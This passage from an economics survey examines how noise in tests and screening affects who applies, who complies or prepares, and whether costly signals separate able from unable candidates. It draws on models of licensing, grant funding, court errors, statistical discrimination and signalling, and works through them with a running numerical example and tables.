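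Risk is a further obstacle. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Wage—Productivity Gaps* (Guasch and Weiss, 1982) analyses a labour market in which firms choose a hiring standard, wages and an application fee. If productivity within each ability group follows a bell curve, workers who pass earn more than they produce and those who fail earn less than they produce after paying the fee, so applying is risky even for able workers. *Self selection in the labor market* (Guasch and Weiss, 1981) suggests that application fees might fail because applicants may dislike risk and may not know their own ability.

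An employer can charge a fee even if applicants dislike risk, because it can make the gamble smaller. Suppose everyone could earn 1,000 a week elsewhere. The employer hires all applicants at 1,000, charges a fee of 5 and pays a bonus of 10 to those who pass the test. With e = 0.10, an able applicant expects a bonus of 9 and an unable one expects 1, so only the able apply, and neither group has much at stake. This works because the job without the bonus is no better than the alternative. A licensing board cannot reduce the stakes this way, because the reward for passing is the licence itself.

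Candidates' uncertainty about their own ability is more damaging. If candidates know nothing about their ability, they all expect the same chance of passing, and no cost can separate the able from the unable. Partial knowledge can help very little. Suppose each candidate in the running example has an 80% chance of judging their own ability correctly. Of the 100 candidates, 24 able and 14 unable ones think they are able. With e = 0.10 and c = 0.2R, only these 38 apply, and the screener earns 0.202. It would earn 0.27 if candidates knew their ability and 0.20 if everyone took the test. Almost all the benefit of self-selection is lost because six able candidates stay away and 14 unable ones apply, having misjudged their ability.

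Because of such doubts, a screener can also weaken self-selection by adding a preliminary check. Koren (2023), in *The Gatekeeper Effect*, studies a noisy check before a costly test. Candidates pay for the test only if they get through the check, and getting through makes them more confident that they are able. In the running example with e = 0.10, someone who sees a 10% chance of being able has an 18% chance of passing and will not pay 0.2R to try. If a free check with a 30% error rate lets that person through, the chance of being able rises to 21% and the chance of passing to 26%, so the test becomes worth taking. Koren finds that a check can make the final selection less accurate by attracting weaker applicants. When two candidates compete, the one whom the check judges less accurately is also more reluctant to apply.

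### How accuracy affects participation when candidates compete

In the running example, neither the reward nor the pass mark depends on who else applies. In research funding, by contrast, applicants compete for a limited budget. In *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, Adda and Ottaviani (2024) model researchers who know the merit of their projects. These researchers apply if their chance of winning a grant is at least the cost of applying divided by the grant's value.

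If the funder keeps the pass mark fixed and the noise is symmetric, more noise increases applications when this ratio is below one half and reduces them when it is above. The running example follows the same pattern. But with a fixed budget, more noise always increases applications. Noise makes the chance of winning depend less on merit, so strong applicants win less often. To spend the whole budget, the funder has to lower its standard, which brings in weaker applicants.

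Perfect evaluation can even drive everyone away if the funder supports a fixed share of applications. Suppose the funder supports half of the applications. The weaker half of the candidates know they will lose, so they don't bother to apply. Then only half of the remaining candidates can win, so the weaker half of that group withdraws too, and this continues until nobody is left. Some noise in the evaluation can prevent this collapse by giving weaker candidates a chance.

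Adda and Ottaviani tested their prediction about noise using a reform at the European Research Council, which funds research across the EU. After 2014, the council divided its budget among all fields in proportion to the applications each received. It had previously done this only within three broad domains. They used reviewers' grades at Norway's research council to measure how noisy evaluation was in each field. An increase of one standard deviation in a field's noise raised its applications and its share of the budget by 0.4 standard deviations. For this estimate, they assumed that fields that are noisy to evaluate in Norway are also noisy at the European council.

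A more accurate test can discourage people from taking it even when there is no limit on how many can succeed. In Kartik and colleagues' model of voluntary testing, a candidate's wage equals the market's estimate of their quality, and candidates above some level of quality pay to take the test. The weakest of these candidates only just finds it worthwhile. Before any result is seen, the market's estimate of this person's quality is the average for everyone who takes the test, which is too high. A more accurate test corrects more of this overestimate, so the candidate gains less by taking it.

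Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, candidates know their own, and the test costs 20. If the test always reveals quality, only candidates above 40 take it. Someone at 40 would earn 40 − 20 = 20 by taking it, the same as the wage of those who decline, whose average quality is 20. If the result is blank a fifth of the time, candidates down to 25 take the test, because a blank result earns them the average wage of everyone tested. If it is blank two-fifths of the time, everyone takes it. The better test leaves the market knowing less about people in the lower part of the range. Kartik and colleagues point out that the better test may still be an improvement if wages merely divide a fixed total, because fewer people pay for it.

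Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance Is Bliss*, reach the opposite conclusion, that errors discourage weaker candidates. In their model, a firm hires a manager, receives a noisy forecast of whether the manager's project will succeed, and then decides whether to invest. The firm cannot commit in advance to how it will use the forecast. Suppose it invests whenever success is more likely than not, and the forecast is wrong with probability q. By Bayes' rule, a favourable forecast leads to investment only if the manager's own chance of success exceeds q. Managers with a 15% chance therefore have no reason to join a firm whose forecasts are wrong 30% of the time, but they will join one whose forecasts are wrong 10% of the time. A more accurate forecast improves the firm's investment decisions but attracts weaker managers. Feng and colleagues find that the second effect is larger when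 the firm's information is poor to begin with, so a small improvement can make the firm worse off.

Candidates may also choose between tests. Hancart models two firms that each announce a test and an acceptance rule, and each candidate then applies to one. When pay is fixed and neither firm is short of places, the only symmetric equilibrium has both firms using the most accurate test available but the easiest one that could still affect a hiring decision. Accuracy attracts good candidates because they benefit most from it. Difficulty attracts weak ones, because to draw anyone to a harder test, a firm would also have to accept more of those who fail. The firms therefore identify the worst candidates precisely but learn little about how the rest differ.

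When places are scarce, both firms choose the hardest test instead and accept only some of the candidates who pass. An easier test would raise a candidate's chance of passing but lower the chance of getting a place after passing, and strong candidates prefer the harder test with the surer place. Competition over wages has a similar effect, because strong candidates will risk a hard test for higher pay.

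## How errors weaken the reason to comply or prepare

Until now each candidate has been either able or unable from the start. But a firm can choose whether to follow the rules, and a student can choose whether to learn the material. Suppose that everyone takes the test, that passing brings the reward R as before, and that complying or preparing costs a person k. Someone who complies expects TR − k, and someone who does not expects FR, so complying is worthwhile when

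k ≤ R(T − F).

The most anyone will spend on complying is therefore the reward times the pass-rate gap. If a licence is worth 10,000 and the test errs 10% of the time in each direction, people will spend up to 8,000 to comply. If it errs 30% of the time, they will spend only up to 4,000.

Errors thus reduce the number of able people as well as the screener's chance of finding them. In the running example, suppose the cost of becoming able is spread evenly between zero and 3.33R, so that 30% of candidates become able if the test is perfect. An error rate of e lowers that share to 0.30(1 − 2e). At e = 0.10, 24 candidates in 100 become able. The test passes about 22 of them and 8 of the other 76, which gives the screener 0.14 per candidate instead of the 0.20 it earned when ability was fixed. The test becomes worthless at an error rate of 19% instead of 30%.

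### Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

An extra percentage point of false fails narrows the gap as much as an extra point of false passes. The economist Ivan Png published this result about courts in 1986. A conviction corresponds to failing the test, and R is the punishment that an acquitted person avoids. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, illustrate the result with a fine of $50 and a court that convicts half of all offenders. Anyone who gains more than $25 from the crime commits it. If the court also fines a tenth of innocent people, they pay $5 on average, and the crime is worth committing for a gain of more than $20. Acquitting another tenth of all offenders instead would also lower the threshold to $20.

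Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, object that a court can only make mistakes about people who come before it, and people who obey the law seldom do. Many offences go to trial only if someone has suffered harm. Suppose that half of offenders stand trial, but only 1% of everyone else. Wrongly acquitting ten more of every hundred offenders tried would lower an offender's expected punishment by 5% of the full sentence, while wrongly convicting ten more of every hundred innocent defendants would raise a law-abiding person's expected punishment by only 0.1%.

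The compliance condition still holds despite this objection, as long as T and F are the chances for everyone who decides whether to comply, not just for those who reach court. Png's symmetry therefore applies much better to an exam or a routine inspection, which people face regardless of what they have done, than to a robbery trial.

A court can also convict someone of a crime that another person committed. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that this risk has no direct effect on deterrence, because a person faces it whether or not they commit a crime themselves. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that when a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their example, if everyone has a 10% chance of being convicted of someone else's crime, the chance of conviction for one's own crime falls from 50% to 40%, and the threshold is again $20.

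Their reply assumes that the court would otherwise have convicted the real offender. Lando had already argued that this happens too rarely to have more than a small effect. Even if there were one wrongful conviction for every ten crimes, and a correct acquittal would have led the police to the offender in 30% of those cases, eliminating wrongful convictions would raise an offender's risk of punishment by only three percentage points. Lando's position seems stronger here, since most of the disagreement is about the size of the effect. Experimental results are also divided. *Judicial error and cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran) found that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals had equal effects, while *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) found that wrongful convictions weakened deterrence more.

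### The cutoff that motivates best

On the ROC graph, T − F is the height of the curve above the diagonal. It is greatest where the curve's slope is 1, which is at the score that able and unable candidates are equally likely to get. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with outcome performativity*, notes that a cutoff at this score, where the two score distributions cross, creates the strongest possible incentive. Unlike the cutoff that selects best, its position does not depend on how many people are able or how serious the screener's mistakes are. In the running example, the cutoff that selects best is where the slope is 2.33.

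For the bell-curve tests, with averages of 50 and 60, the motivating cutoff is always 55.

| Noise | Gap at the motivating cutoff (55) | Selecting cutoff | Gap at the selecting cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.68 | 57 | 0.64 |
| 10 points | 0.38 | 63 | 0.28 |
| 20 points | 0.20 | 89 | 0.05 |

When a test is accurate, nearly the same cutoff works well for both selection and motivation. But if the test has 20 points of noise, the cutoff that selects well provides only a quarter of the incentive to comply or prepare that a different cutoff could.

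A screener that takes preparation into account should therefore be more lenient. For the test with 10 points of noise, suppose that preparation costs are spread evenly from zero, at a density that leads 30% of people to prepare when the cutoff is 63. The screener then earns 0.05 per candidate. If it posts a cutoff of 56 instead, 41% prepare and it earns 0.11. But once they have prepared, it would earn more by raising the cutoff to 58, so it has a reason to abandon the cutoff it posted.

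### How low expectations confirm themselves

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, study employers who post no cutoff and apply whatever standard suits their beliefs. Workers belong to two groups that employers can tell apart. The groups have the same range of preparation costs, and the test is equally accurate for both. After seeing a worker's group and score, the employer decides whether to offer a better job, which only prepared workers do well.

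The two groups can end up with different results on the test with 10 points of noise, given the stakes of the running example. In each group, 10 of every 100 people prepare at no cost, 20 can prepare at a cost of 0.2R, and the other 70 could prepare only at a cost above R.

Suppose employers expect 30% of the first group to be prepared. Their best cutoff is 63, where the gap is 0.28. Preparing is then worth 0.28R, so the 20 people who can prepare for 0.2R do so, and 30% of the group is prepared.

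Now suppose employers expect only 10% of the second group to be prepared. A good score from this group is more likely to be luck, so the best cutoff rises to 77. Only 4.5% of prepared workers and 0.4% of unprepared ones reach it. Preparing is worth just 0.04R, so the 20 people don't prepare, and 10% of the group is prepared, as employers expected.

Employers in this example have accurate beliefs and no dislike of the second group, yet a prepared worker has a 36% chance of getting the better job in the first group and a 4.5% chance in the second. The 20 people would prepare only if employers expected at least 23% of the group to do so, so moderate optimism among employers would not help. Employers also lose, earning 0.05 per candidate from the first group but only 0.001 from the second. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) notes that in Coate and Loury's model, too,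 firms and workers are both better off when firms correctly expect more workers to prepare.

Coate and Loury ask whether the government could end the trap by requiring employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. If the second group is a small minority, employers comply by changing only its cutoff, which in the example they would have to lower from 77 to 61. The gap would then rise to 0.33, the 20 people would prepare, and the two groups would become alike, so the requirement could be dropped.

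But a cutoff can also be too low to give most people a reason to prepare. Suppose 70 people in every 100 in the example can now prepare at a cost of 0.1R, and only 20 face a cost above R. Employers may expect 80% of the first group to prepare and set a cutoff of 41, and expect 10% of the second group to prepare and set a cutoff of 77. Both expectations would prove correct. Equal shares would then require a cutoff of 35 for the second group, which nearly everyone would reach with or without preparation. Preparing would raise the chance of passing by only 0.06, so the 70 people still would not prepare. Coate and Loury find that such a policy can even worsen employers' view of the group. They expect better results from rewarding workers directly for their advancement, which increases R without requiring employers to lower the cutoff.

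Another possible remedy is to hide group membership, which Patty and Penn (2022) analyse in *Ban The Box?* using the campaign to stop employers from asking about criminal records. Unlike Coate and Loury, they assume that one group has fewer opportunities to become qualified. If the test is very precise, hiding the information helps the disadvantaged group when opportunities are common in the population as a whole, hurts it when they are rare, and always hurts the employer. If the test is less precise, hiding the information can benefit both employers and workers.

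The accuracy of an assessment may depend on what the employer expects. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022) models an employer with limited attention who looks more closely at the group that invests in skills. That group invests because the employer is looking. Under some conditions this arrangement is the most profitable one for the employer, who may therefore have no interest in ending it.

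### When a designer gains from discouraging compliance

Coate and Loury's trap would disappear if employers could post a cutoff of 55 for both groups and keep to it. But a screener that can commit to a rule does not always use this to encourage compliance. Penn and Patty (2025) prove in *Classification in Equilibrium* that when a designer can commit to a rule and knows how people will respond, the best rule needs only one cutoff but may accept the people who score *below* it.

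The designer may do this even if its only aim is to classify as many people correctly as possible. Penn and Patty, in *Algorithmic Classification*, give an example with a reward of 5 and scores one standard deviation apart, as on the test with 10 points of noise. The cost of complying averages 0.5 in one group and 0.75 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Some people have negative costs, meaning that they would comply even without a reward. Converted to the scale used above, the most accurate rules are:

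| | Low-cost group | High-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Share complying without a test | 31% | 23% |
| Most accurate rule | Accept scores above 48 | Accept scores below 36 |
| Share complying under the rule | 85% | 13% |
| Share classified correctly | 81% | 80% |

In the high-cost group, 8% of people who do not comply score below 36, compared with 0.8% of those who do. Complying therefore lowers the chance of a reward by about seven percentage points, and some people who would have complied anyway stop. The designer gains because a noisy test misclassifies fewer people when nearly everyone behaves the same way. Telling compliers from non-compliers is hardest when half the group complies.

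Penn calculates that, for the high-cost group, switching from the best ordinary cutoff to the reversed rule would raise the share of people classified correctly only from 78.7% to 80.1%, while cutting compliance from 81% to 13%. A reversed rule would also be hard to use in practice, since most people can lower their scores on purpose, a possibility the model excludes. The example is still a serious warning about making accuracy the goal. Penn and Patty show that for any reward and any level of noise, there are two distributions of costs for which the most accurate rules encourage one group to comply and discourage the other.

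The running example's payoff avoids this problem. With a fixed group, the same cutoff maximises both the payoff and accuracy, which is the share of people classified correctly. But accuracy equals the payoff plus the share of people who are unable, so when people react, a designer can increase accuracy by making more of them unable.

Penn and Patty give two conditions that rule out a reversed cutoff. First, the designer must not prefer someone who has not complied to someone who has, either among the people it accepts or among those it rejects. Second, it must not prefer mistakes to correct decisions for both kinds of people. Maximising accuracy fails the first condition because rejecting someone who has not complied counts as a success, while rejecting someone who has complied counts as a failure. Maximising compliance meets both conditions. So does the rule used by the screener in the running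 example, which accepts people only when the chance that they have complied exceeds some fixed level.

Comparing accuracy across the two groups, or the error rates that audits of algorithms measure, could easily miss how the rules affect behaviour. Penn and Patty, in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, propose asking whether a rule gives different groups similar incentives. If the reward is the same for everyone, this means that the gap in pass rates between people who comply and people who don't should be similar in each group.

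A designer's goals can also be a poor guide to how its rule treats people. In another of Penn and Patty's examples, a designer receives a bonus for every rejection and therefore chooses a more lenient cutoff. The leniency reduces compliance from 98% to 96%, which leaves more people to reject. Everyone who takes the test prefers this rule, because compliant people still almost always pass and the others now have some chance of passing.

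When people can cheat, by which Penn and Patty mean getting a better score without the full burden of complying, the best rule may need two cutoffs. In one example, cheaters score almost as well as people who comply, and the most accurate single cutoff leads 65% of people to comply and 35% to cheat. A rule that rejects only a middle band of scores reduces cheating to 21%, with compliance at 63%, because people who do neither can now be accepted for a very low score. Accuracy rises only from 61% to 62%. In a different example, the more accurate rule accepts only a narrow middle band and increases cheating from almost nothing to 18%.

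### When preparation is a matter of degree

The compliance condition covers only the choice between preparing and not preparing, but students also choose how much to study. Suppose a student would score 50 on average without studying, the cutoff is 60, the noise is 10 points, and each extra point of expected score takes effort worth 0.02R. Another point is worth the effort if it raises the chance of passing by more than two percentage points. Studying more therefore remains worthwhile until the student expects to score about 72, with a 12% chance of failing.

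If the examiner raises the cutoff to 65, the student studies enough to score five points more and still fails 12% of the time. This continues until the cutoff reaches about 82, when passing costs more than it is worth and the student gives up. Bertola (2025), in *Equilibrium Failure Rates in Tests of Endogenous Competence*, shows that the failure rate does not change with the cutoff when each extra unit of competence costs the same, and changes only partly when further units cost more. It depends much more on the precision of the test, as the same student shows at a cutoff of 60:

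| Noise | Expected score above the cutoff | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8.3 | 5% |
| 10 points | 11.8 | 12% |
| 12 points | 12.1 | 16% |
| 15 points | 11.3 | 23% |
| 20 points | Does not study | 69% |

A high failure rate is better evidence of a noisy test than of a demanding one. Bertola concludes that if test-takers often fail, the result must seem very random to them.

The table also shows that a more precise test can reduce effort. When the noise falls from 12 points to 5, the student studies less because a smaller safety margin is enough. Bertola (2024), in *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments*, finds that when the noise follows a bell curve, greater precision increases preparation only if the chance of passing is between about 16% and 84%. People above that range need less protection against bad luck, while those below it are relying on good luck, which a more precise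 test makes less likely.

A more precise test can weaken the incentive in the same way when preparation is all or nothing. If the cutoff is 65, even able candidates, who average 60, need some luck to pass. Halving the noise from 10 points to 5 cuts their pass rate, T, from 31% to 16%, and cuts the pass rate of the other candidates, F, from 7% to almost zero. The gap between the two rates therefore shrinks from 24 to 16 percentage points. The screener would have to lower the cutoff to benefit from the more precise test.

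Png's result is also limited when people can leave a safety margin. Lando points out that a driver who fears an inaccurate speed camera can drive well below the limit, so the risk of a wrongful fine may increase compliance. Earlier work cited by Lando found that moderate uncertainty tends to make people comply more than the law requires, while great uncertainty can make them comply less. The student similarly studies more as the noise rises from 5 points to 12, but does not study at all when it reaches 20.

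When each further improvement takes more effort than the last, Bertola finds that a person may have two sensible plans: to aim above the cutoff and risk failing, or to aim below it and hope to pass. A slightly higher cutoff can make someone switch abruptly from the first plan to the second, and so from studying hard to giving up. Few people then aim for a score close to the cutoff, and Bertola finds the expected dip in the number of scores there in an exam that about half the candidates passed. An examiner who raises the cutoff in such a class may get a little more work from some students and much less from others.

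## When noise in a costly signal ends separation

This report has so far assumed that preparation makes people more able, but often it only makes them look more able. Coaching for an entrance exam, for example, may raise a candidate's score without changing how well that person would do on the course. Schooling works this way in Spence's model of the job market, where the employer sees exactly how much schooling each worker has. If the employer sees only a noisy score instead, full separation can fail, and a more precise score does not always restore it.

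### What noise does to beliefs

In Spence's example, any schooling requirement between 1 and 2 separates the workers. If the requirement is 1.5, nobody chooses 1.2, so the employer can believe anything about a worker with 1.2 without ever being proved wrong. Theorists have tried to narrow the possibilities with *refinements*, rules about what it is reasonable to believe after an unexpected action.

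Noise makes such rules unnecessary. If luck follows a bell curve, any amount of effort can produce any score, so the employer can use Bayes' rule to judge a candidate with any score. That judgment depends on the share of candidates who are able, which has no effect on the requirement in Spence's separating outcome.

Mirman and Matthews (1983), in *Equilibrium Limit Pricing*, model an established firm whose prices influence whether a rival enters its market. The rival sees the price but not the firm's private information about the industry, and random changes in demand also affect the price. The equilibrium can be unique, unlike in most signalling models, and it depends on the rival's prior beliefs.

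Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997), in *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, used noise to choose among the many equilibria of a noiseless game. They kept only those that survive slight noise in what the screener sees. When the screener has just two responses, such as accepting and rejecting, often only one equilibrium survives. In every surviving equilibrium, the screener sometimes makes a decision it would reverse if it knew the truth, and these errors remain even as the noise that causes them shrinks to zero.

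The running example, with 30 able candidates in 100 and equal stakes, shows how this can happen. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to a candidate, and each unit of effort lowers an unable candidate's payoff by 1 and an able candidate's by a half, as in Spence's example. Without noise, a cutoff of 1.5 separates the two groups perfectly.

If the test has a little noise, a score of 1.4 almost certainly belongs to an able candidate who had bad luck, because unable candidates make no effort. The screener gains by accepting that score, so it lowers the cutoff. Able candidates then make less effort, which gives the screener a reason to lower the cutoff again. This continues until the cutoff is close to 1, where the effort becomes worthwhile for unable candidates too.

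Everyone who tries to pass aims slightly above the cutoff to guard against bad luck. Each unit of this margin costs unable candidates twice as much, so they leave a smaller margin and are twice as likely as able candidates to score right at the cutoff. The screener must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting at that score, so equal numbers of able and unable candidates must score there. If 30 able candidates try to pass, 15 unable ones must try too. The screener therefore accepts 30 able and 15 unable candidates and earns 0.15 per candidate, half of what perfect selection would give, however small the noise becomes.

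### Aiming above the cutoff or giving up

Si and Zhou analyse the same problem with a continuous range of ability. A candidate of ability θ can make any effort e at a cost of e/θ, and acceptance is worth 1. The score is

s = e + ε/ρ,

where ε is luck and ρ is the precision of the test. The screener accepts scores above a cutoff τ, and candidates are worth accepting only if their ability exceeds some level.

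Candidates have two sensible plans, as in Bertola's model of exams. One is to make no effort and hope to pass by luck. The other is to aim above the cutoff, adding effort until the density of the noise at the distance between effort and cutoff has fallen to 1/θ, the cost of another unit of effort for a candidate of ability θ. Because this cost is lower for abler candidates, everyone above some threshold θ̂ chooses the second plan and everyone below it makes no effort.

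The screener sets its cutoff where a candidate who scores exactly τ is worth nothing on average. Let v(θ) be the value of accepting a candidate, g(θ) the density of candidates at each ability, and f the density of the noise. The condition is then

f(τ) × ∫ v(θ)g(θ) dθ (over those below θ̂) + ∫ v(θ)g(θ)/θ dθ (over those above θ̂) = 0.

The first term covers candidates who made no effort and reached the cutoff by luck, and the second covers those who tried. The 1/θ in the second term comes from their choice of effort and means that the less able among them are over-represented at the cutoff. In equilibrium, the screener's cutoff and the candidates' threshold are each the best response to the other.

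If the average candidate is not worth accepting, there is a pooling equilibrium in which no candidate makes any effort, however precise the test is. When the test is very imprecise, this is the only equilibrium, because effort raises the chance of passing too little to be worthwhile. Above a certain level of precision, partial separation is also possible.

### How precision can harm the screener

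In one of Si and Zhou's examples, ability is spread evenly from 5 to 15, and accepting someone of ability θ is worth θ − 11. Forty per cent of candidates are therefore able. The average candidate is worth −1, so without a test the screener would accept nobody. If it could see ability directly, it would earn 0.80 per candidate. Solving the model's equations for bell-curve noise gives the following results, with noise measured in units of effort:

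| Noise (standard deviation) | Lowest ability that makes an effort | Able who pass (T) | Unable who pass (F) | Screener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.36 | 11.0 | 82% | 5% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 85% | 16% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 92% | 41% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 96% | 51% | 0.29 |
| Almost none | 7.8 | 100% | 54% | 0.28 |

When noise is above about 4, no candidate makes an effort. Between 4 and 3.36, there are equilibria in which only the more capable of the able candidates make an effort. Below 3.36, unable candidates start to make an effort too. As the noise disappears, the pass-rate gap narrows from 77 percentage points to 46, even though the test becomes more accurate.

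At a noise of 2, the cutoff is 4.8. A candidate of ability 15 makes an effort of 7.8, which gives up 52% of the reward for a 93% chance of passing. A candidate of ability 8.2 who makes an effort of 6.8 gives up 83% of the reward for an 84% chance of passing. The net gain is about 1% of the reward, the same as the expected gain from making no effort and passing by chance, so this candidate is on the threshold between making an effort and making none.

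A more precise test directly reduces the chance that people who make no effort pass by luck and the chance that people who do make an effort fail. It also makes effort less risky, which tempts less able candidates to try. At first this does little harm, because the newcomers are only just below the standard. As precision rises further, the newcomers are less able and the direct benefits are nearly exhausted. The screener's payoff peaks at a noise of about 3.2, when one able candidate in six still fails, so more precision starts to lower the payoff well before the test is near-perfect.

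Si and Zhou attribute the harm at high precision mainly to these newcomers. In this example, the newcomers account for the steep part of the fall, but nearly all of them have joined by the time noise falls to 1. The small loss as noise falls further comes from unable candidates who were already making an effort and now fail less often.

The final threshold of 7.8 follows from the screener's condition. As noise vanishes, nobody passes without effort, so the first term disappears, and the threshold has to satisfy

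15 − θ̂ = 11 ln(15/θ̂).

The solution is 7.78. Everyone above that level makes an effort of 7.78, which offsets the whole reward for the weakest of them. The screener accepts 72% of all candidates, and 45% of those accepted are unable.

Without noise, any threshold from 7 to 15 could be an equilibrium, because the people above it would be worth accepting on average. This range includes 11, which sorts candidates perfectly. A common refinement still allows any threshold from 7 to 11. With even the slightest noise, the only equilibria left are a threshold of 7.8 and no effort by anyone.

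The result does not require a constant cost per unit of effort. In Si and Zhou's simulations, the screener's payoff also rises and then falls when each unit of effort costs more than the last. The same happens when candidates can choose only between no effort and a single fixed amount. If that amount costs 8/θ and the test is very precise, everyone with ability above 8 makes the effort because the reward exceeds their cost, and the screener earns 0.35.

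Whether a more precise test makes the scores more informative depends on which candidates the screener wants to tell apart. It distinguishes able candidates better from those who are far below the standard and have given up, but less well from those just below it, because candidates just below the standard now make nearly the same effort as able ones.

Candidates as a whole gain from greater precision once it is high, though the least able lose. As a result, when two groups have the same range of ability but take tests of different quality, the screener may prefer the group it accepts less often. In the example, it accepts 61% of a group tested with a noise of 2 and 69% of a group tested with a noise of 1, but it earns more from the first group and would choose that group if it could invite applications from only one. Si and Zhou suggest that this could help explain why institutions direct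 recruitment towards groups that do less well in their selection, and why some universities have made standardised tests optional. Both practices have other possible explanations, however, and the model does not show which one matters.

### When a little noise leaves only pooling

Bilancini and Boncinelli (2014), in *Small Noise in Signaling Selects Pooling on Minimum Signal*, reach the more drastic conclusion that only pooling on the lowest possible effort is robust to a small amount of noise. Their screener gives a graded response, such as a wage that rises smoothly with its estimate of a worker's ability, rather than accepting or rejecting people.

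In their main example, which uses Spence's numbers, unable workers are worth 1 and able workers 2, and each unit of effort costs them 1 and 0.5 respectively. Effort can range from 0 to 1, and the employer pays what it expects the worker to be worth. If half of the workers are able and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which unable workers make no effort and able workers make an effort of 0.9. Able workers then earn 1.90 on average and unable workers 1.10. An unable worker who made the same effort as the able workers would earn 0.80 more on average, but the effort would cost 0.90.

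If the noise falls to 0.1, an able worker who cuts effort from 0.9 to 0.7 saves 0.10. The score still falls on the able side of the halfway point more than 99% of the time, so the wage hardly changes. Other able workers do the same, and the employer revises its beliefs to match. They would stop cutting at an effort of about 0.43, where a further cut would lower the expected wage by as much as it saved in effort. At that level, an unable worker could imitate them at a cost of 0.43 and raise the expected wage from about 1.02 to 1.98, so the more accurate test causes separation to collapse.

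Bilancini and Boncinelli prove that the first step of this process is general. For any pattern of effort other than everyone choosing the minimum, someone has a reason to cut back if the noise is small enough. Everyone choosing the minimum is an equilibrium at every level of noise, because the employer then learns nothing from the score and nobody gains by raising it.

Their definition of robustness is strict because it requires exactly the same efforts to remain an equilibrium at every lower level of noise. The partial separation that Si and Zhou describe would fail this test too, because its efforts change with the noise. The definition also excludes equilibria in which able and unable workers' efforts differ but shrink with the noise. At a noise of 0.1, for example, there is an equilibrium in which able workers make an effort of 0.02 and unable workers make none. Excluding such equilibria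 makes little practical difference, because a typical score in this one moves the employer's belief by only about five percentage points.

### Why the models disagree

The most important difference is between a graded response and a decision to accept or reject. With a graded response and very little noise, the employer is nearly certain about anyone who scores close to an expected level, so a slightly lower score barely changes the reward. A cutoff makes the reward jump, so someone aiming just above the cutoff can lose the entire reward by making slightly less effort. Bilancini and Boncinelli use this jump to explain why some separation survives in Carlsson and Dasgupta's model but not in their own.

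The effort people would make if nobody were judging them also matters. In the models described so far, they would make none. But able people may enjoy studying or work carefully out of habit, so their scores would reveal something about them even if the screener ignored scores.

In Si and Zhou's example, the response is graded, and a person of ability θ would naturally make an effort of θ. Making more or less effort is costly. The market rewards people according to its estimate of their ability. Everyone exaggerates by the same amount, so the market can subtract it. If both ability and noise have a standard deviation of 10, everyone adds half a point of effort, and the market raises its estimate by half a point for each extra point of score. When the noise falls to 5, both figures rise to 0.8. Less noise leads to more exaggeration, but it always leaves the market better informed.

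The two assumptions combine as follows when the test is precise:

| | Everyone would naturally make the same effort | Abler candidates would naturally make more |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept or reject** | Pooling or partial separation (Si and Zhou) | Separation |
| **Graded response** | Pooling, or nearly so (Bilancini and Boncinelli) | Separation (Si and Zhou's second example) |

The upper right cell comes from *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011), in which the model's only equilibrium is separating.

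The screener's prior beliefs about candidates also matter, at least when it can only accept or reject them. In Si and Zhou's example, candidates are worth accepting if their ability is above 11. If that standard were below 9.1, the screener would accept all candidates and none of them would make an effort, whatever the noise. In another accept-or-reject model, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Noisy signaling*, found that separation disappears at low noise if the screener is pessimistic enough. Bilancini and Boncinelli show that pessimism is not needed when the screener's response is graded.

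These differences suggest where each result might apply. Licences, university places and regulatory approvals are mostly decisions to accept or reject, so the more likely danger there is that a precise test attracts imitators of moderately low ability. Complete pooling is more relevant to pay or credit terms that closely follow the screener's estimate. Even then, it requires that abler people have no natural inclination to score higher, which seems unlikely for schooling.

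### Employers with a test of their own

Employers rarely rely on a costly signal alone, because they can also interview and test the people who send it. Kurlat and Scheuer start from Spence's market, where employers see schooling exactly, and give each firm its own imperfect test. Some firms have better tests than others, but each firm hires only one worker, so the firms with the best tests cannot hire everybody. False passes and false fails have quite different effects in this market.

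When the only errors are false passes, every able worker passes every firm's test, but so do some unable ones, and more of them pass at firms with worse tests. In Spence's example, able workers need at least 1 unit of schooling to separate themselves from unable ones. It costs them 0.5 and earns them a wage of 2, which leaves 1.5. An able worker will therefore skip school if a firm with a good test offers 1.5. The firm breaks even at that wage if half of those who pass its test are able.

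Whether a firm can hire without requiring school depends on how many able workers skip it. If all 30 able workers in a group of 100 skip school, the firm can tolerate a test that passes up to 43% of the 70 unable workers. If only ten of the able workers skip it, the test can pass no more than 14%. As more of the able workers skip school, more firms can hire without requiring it, which allows more workers to skip it.

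Several equilibria may therefore exist, and everyone prefers those with less schooling. There is always an equilibrium in which every able worker studies. In that equilibrium, nobody without schooling is worth more than 1, so even a good test of them is useless. A market can therefore waste the maximum amount on schooling even when its firms are skilled at judging applicants.

Tests also make schooling depend on conditions that don't affect it in Spence's market. If schooling cost able workers 0.8 per unit instead of 0.5, they would accept a wage of 1.2 to avoid it, and a firm paying that wage would break even when only a fifth of those who passed its test were able. Firms with poorer tests could then hire unschooled workers, and fewer people would study. In Spence's separating outcome, all able workers would still get 1 unit, because the requirement depends only on what schooling costs the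 unable.

When tests are imperfect, the number of unable workers also matters. In Spence's separating outcome, one unable worker among thousands is enough to make every able worker study. Kurlat and Scheuer find that imperfect tests always allow an equilibrium in which schooling falls toward zero as unable workers become rare or as the tests approach perfection.

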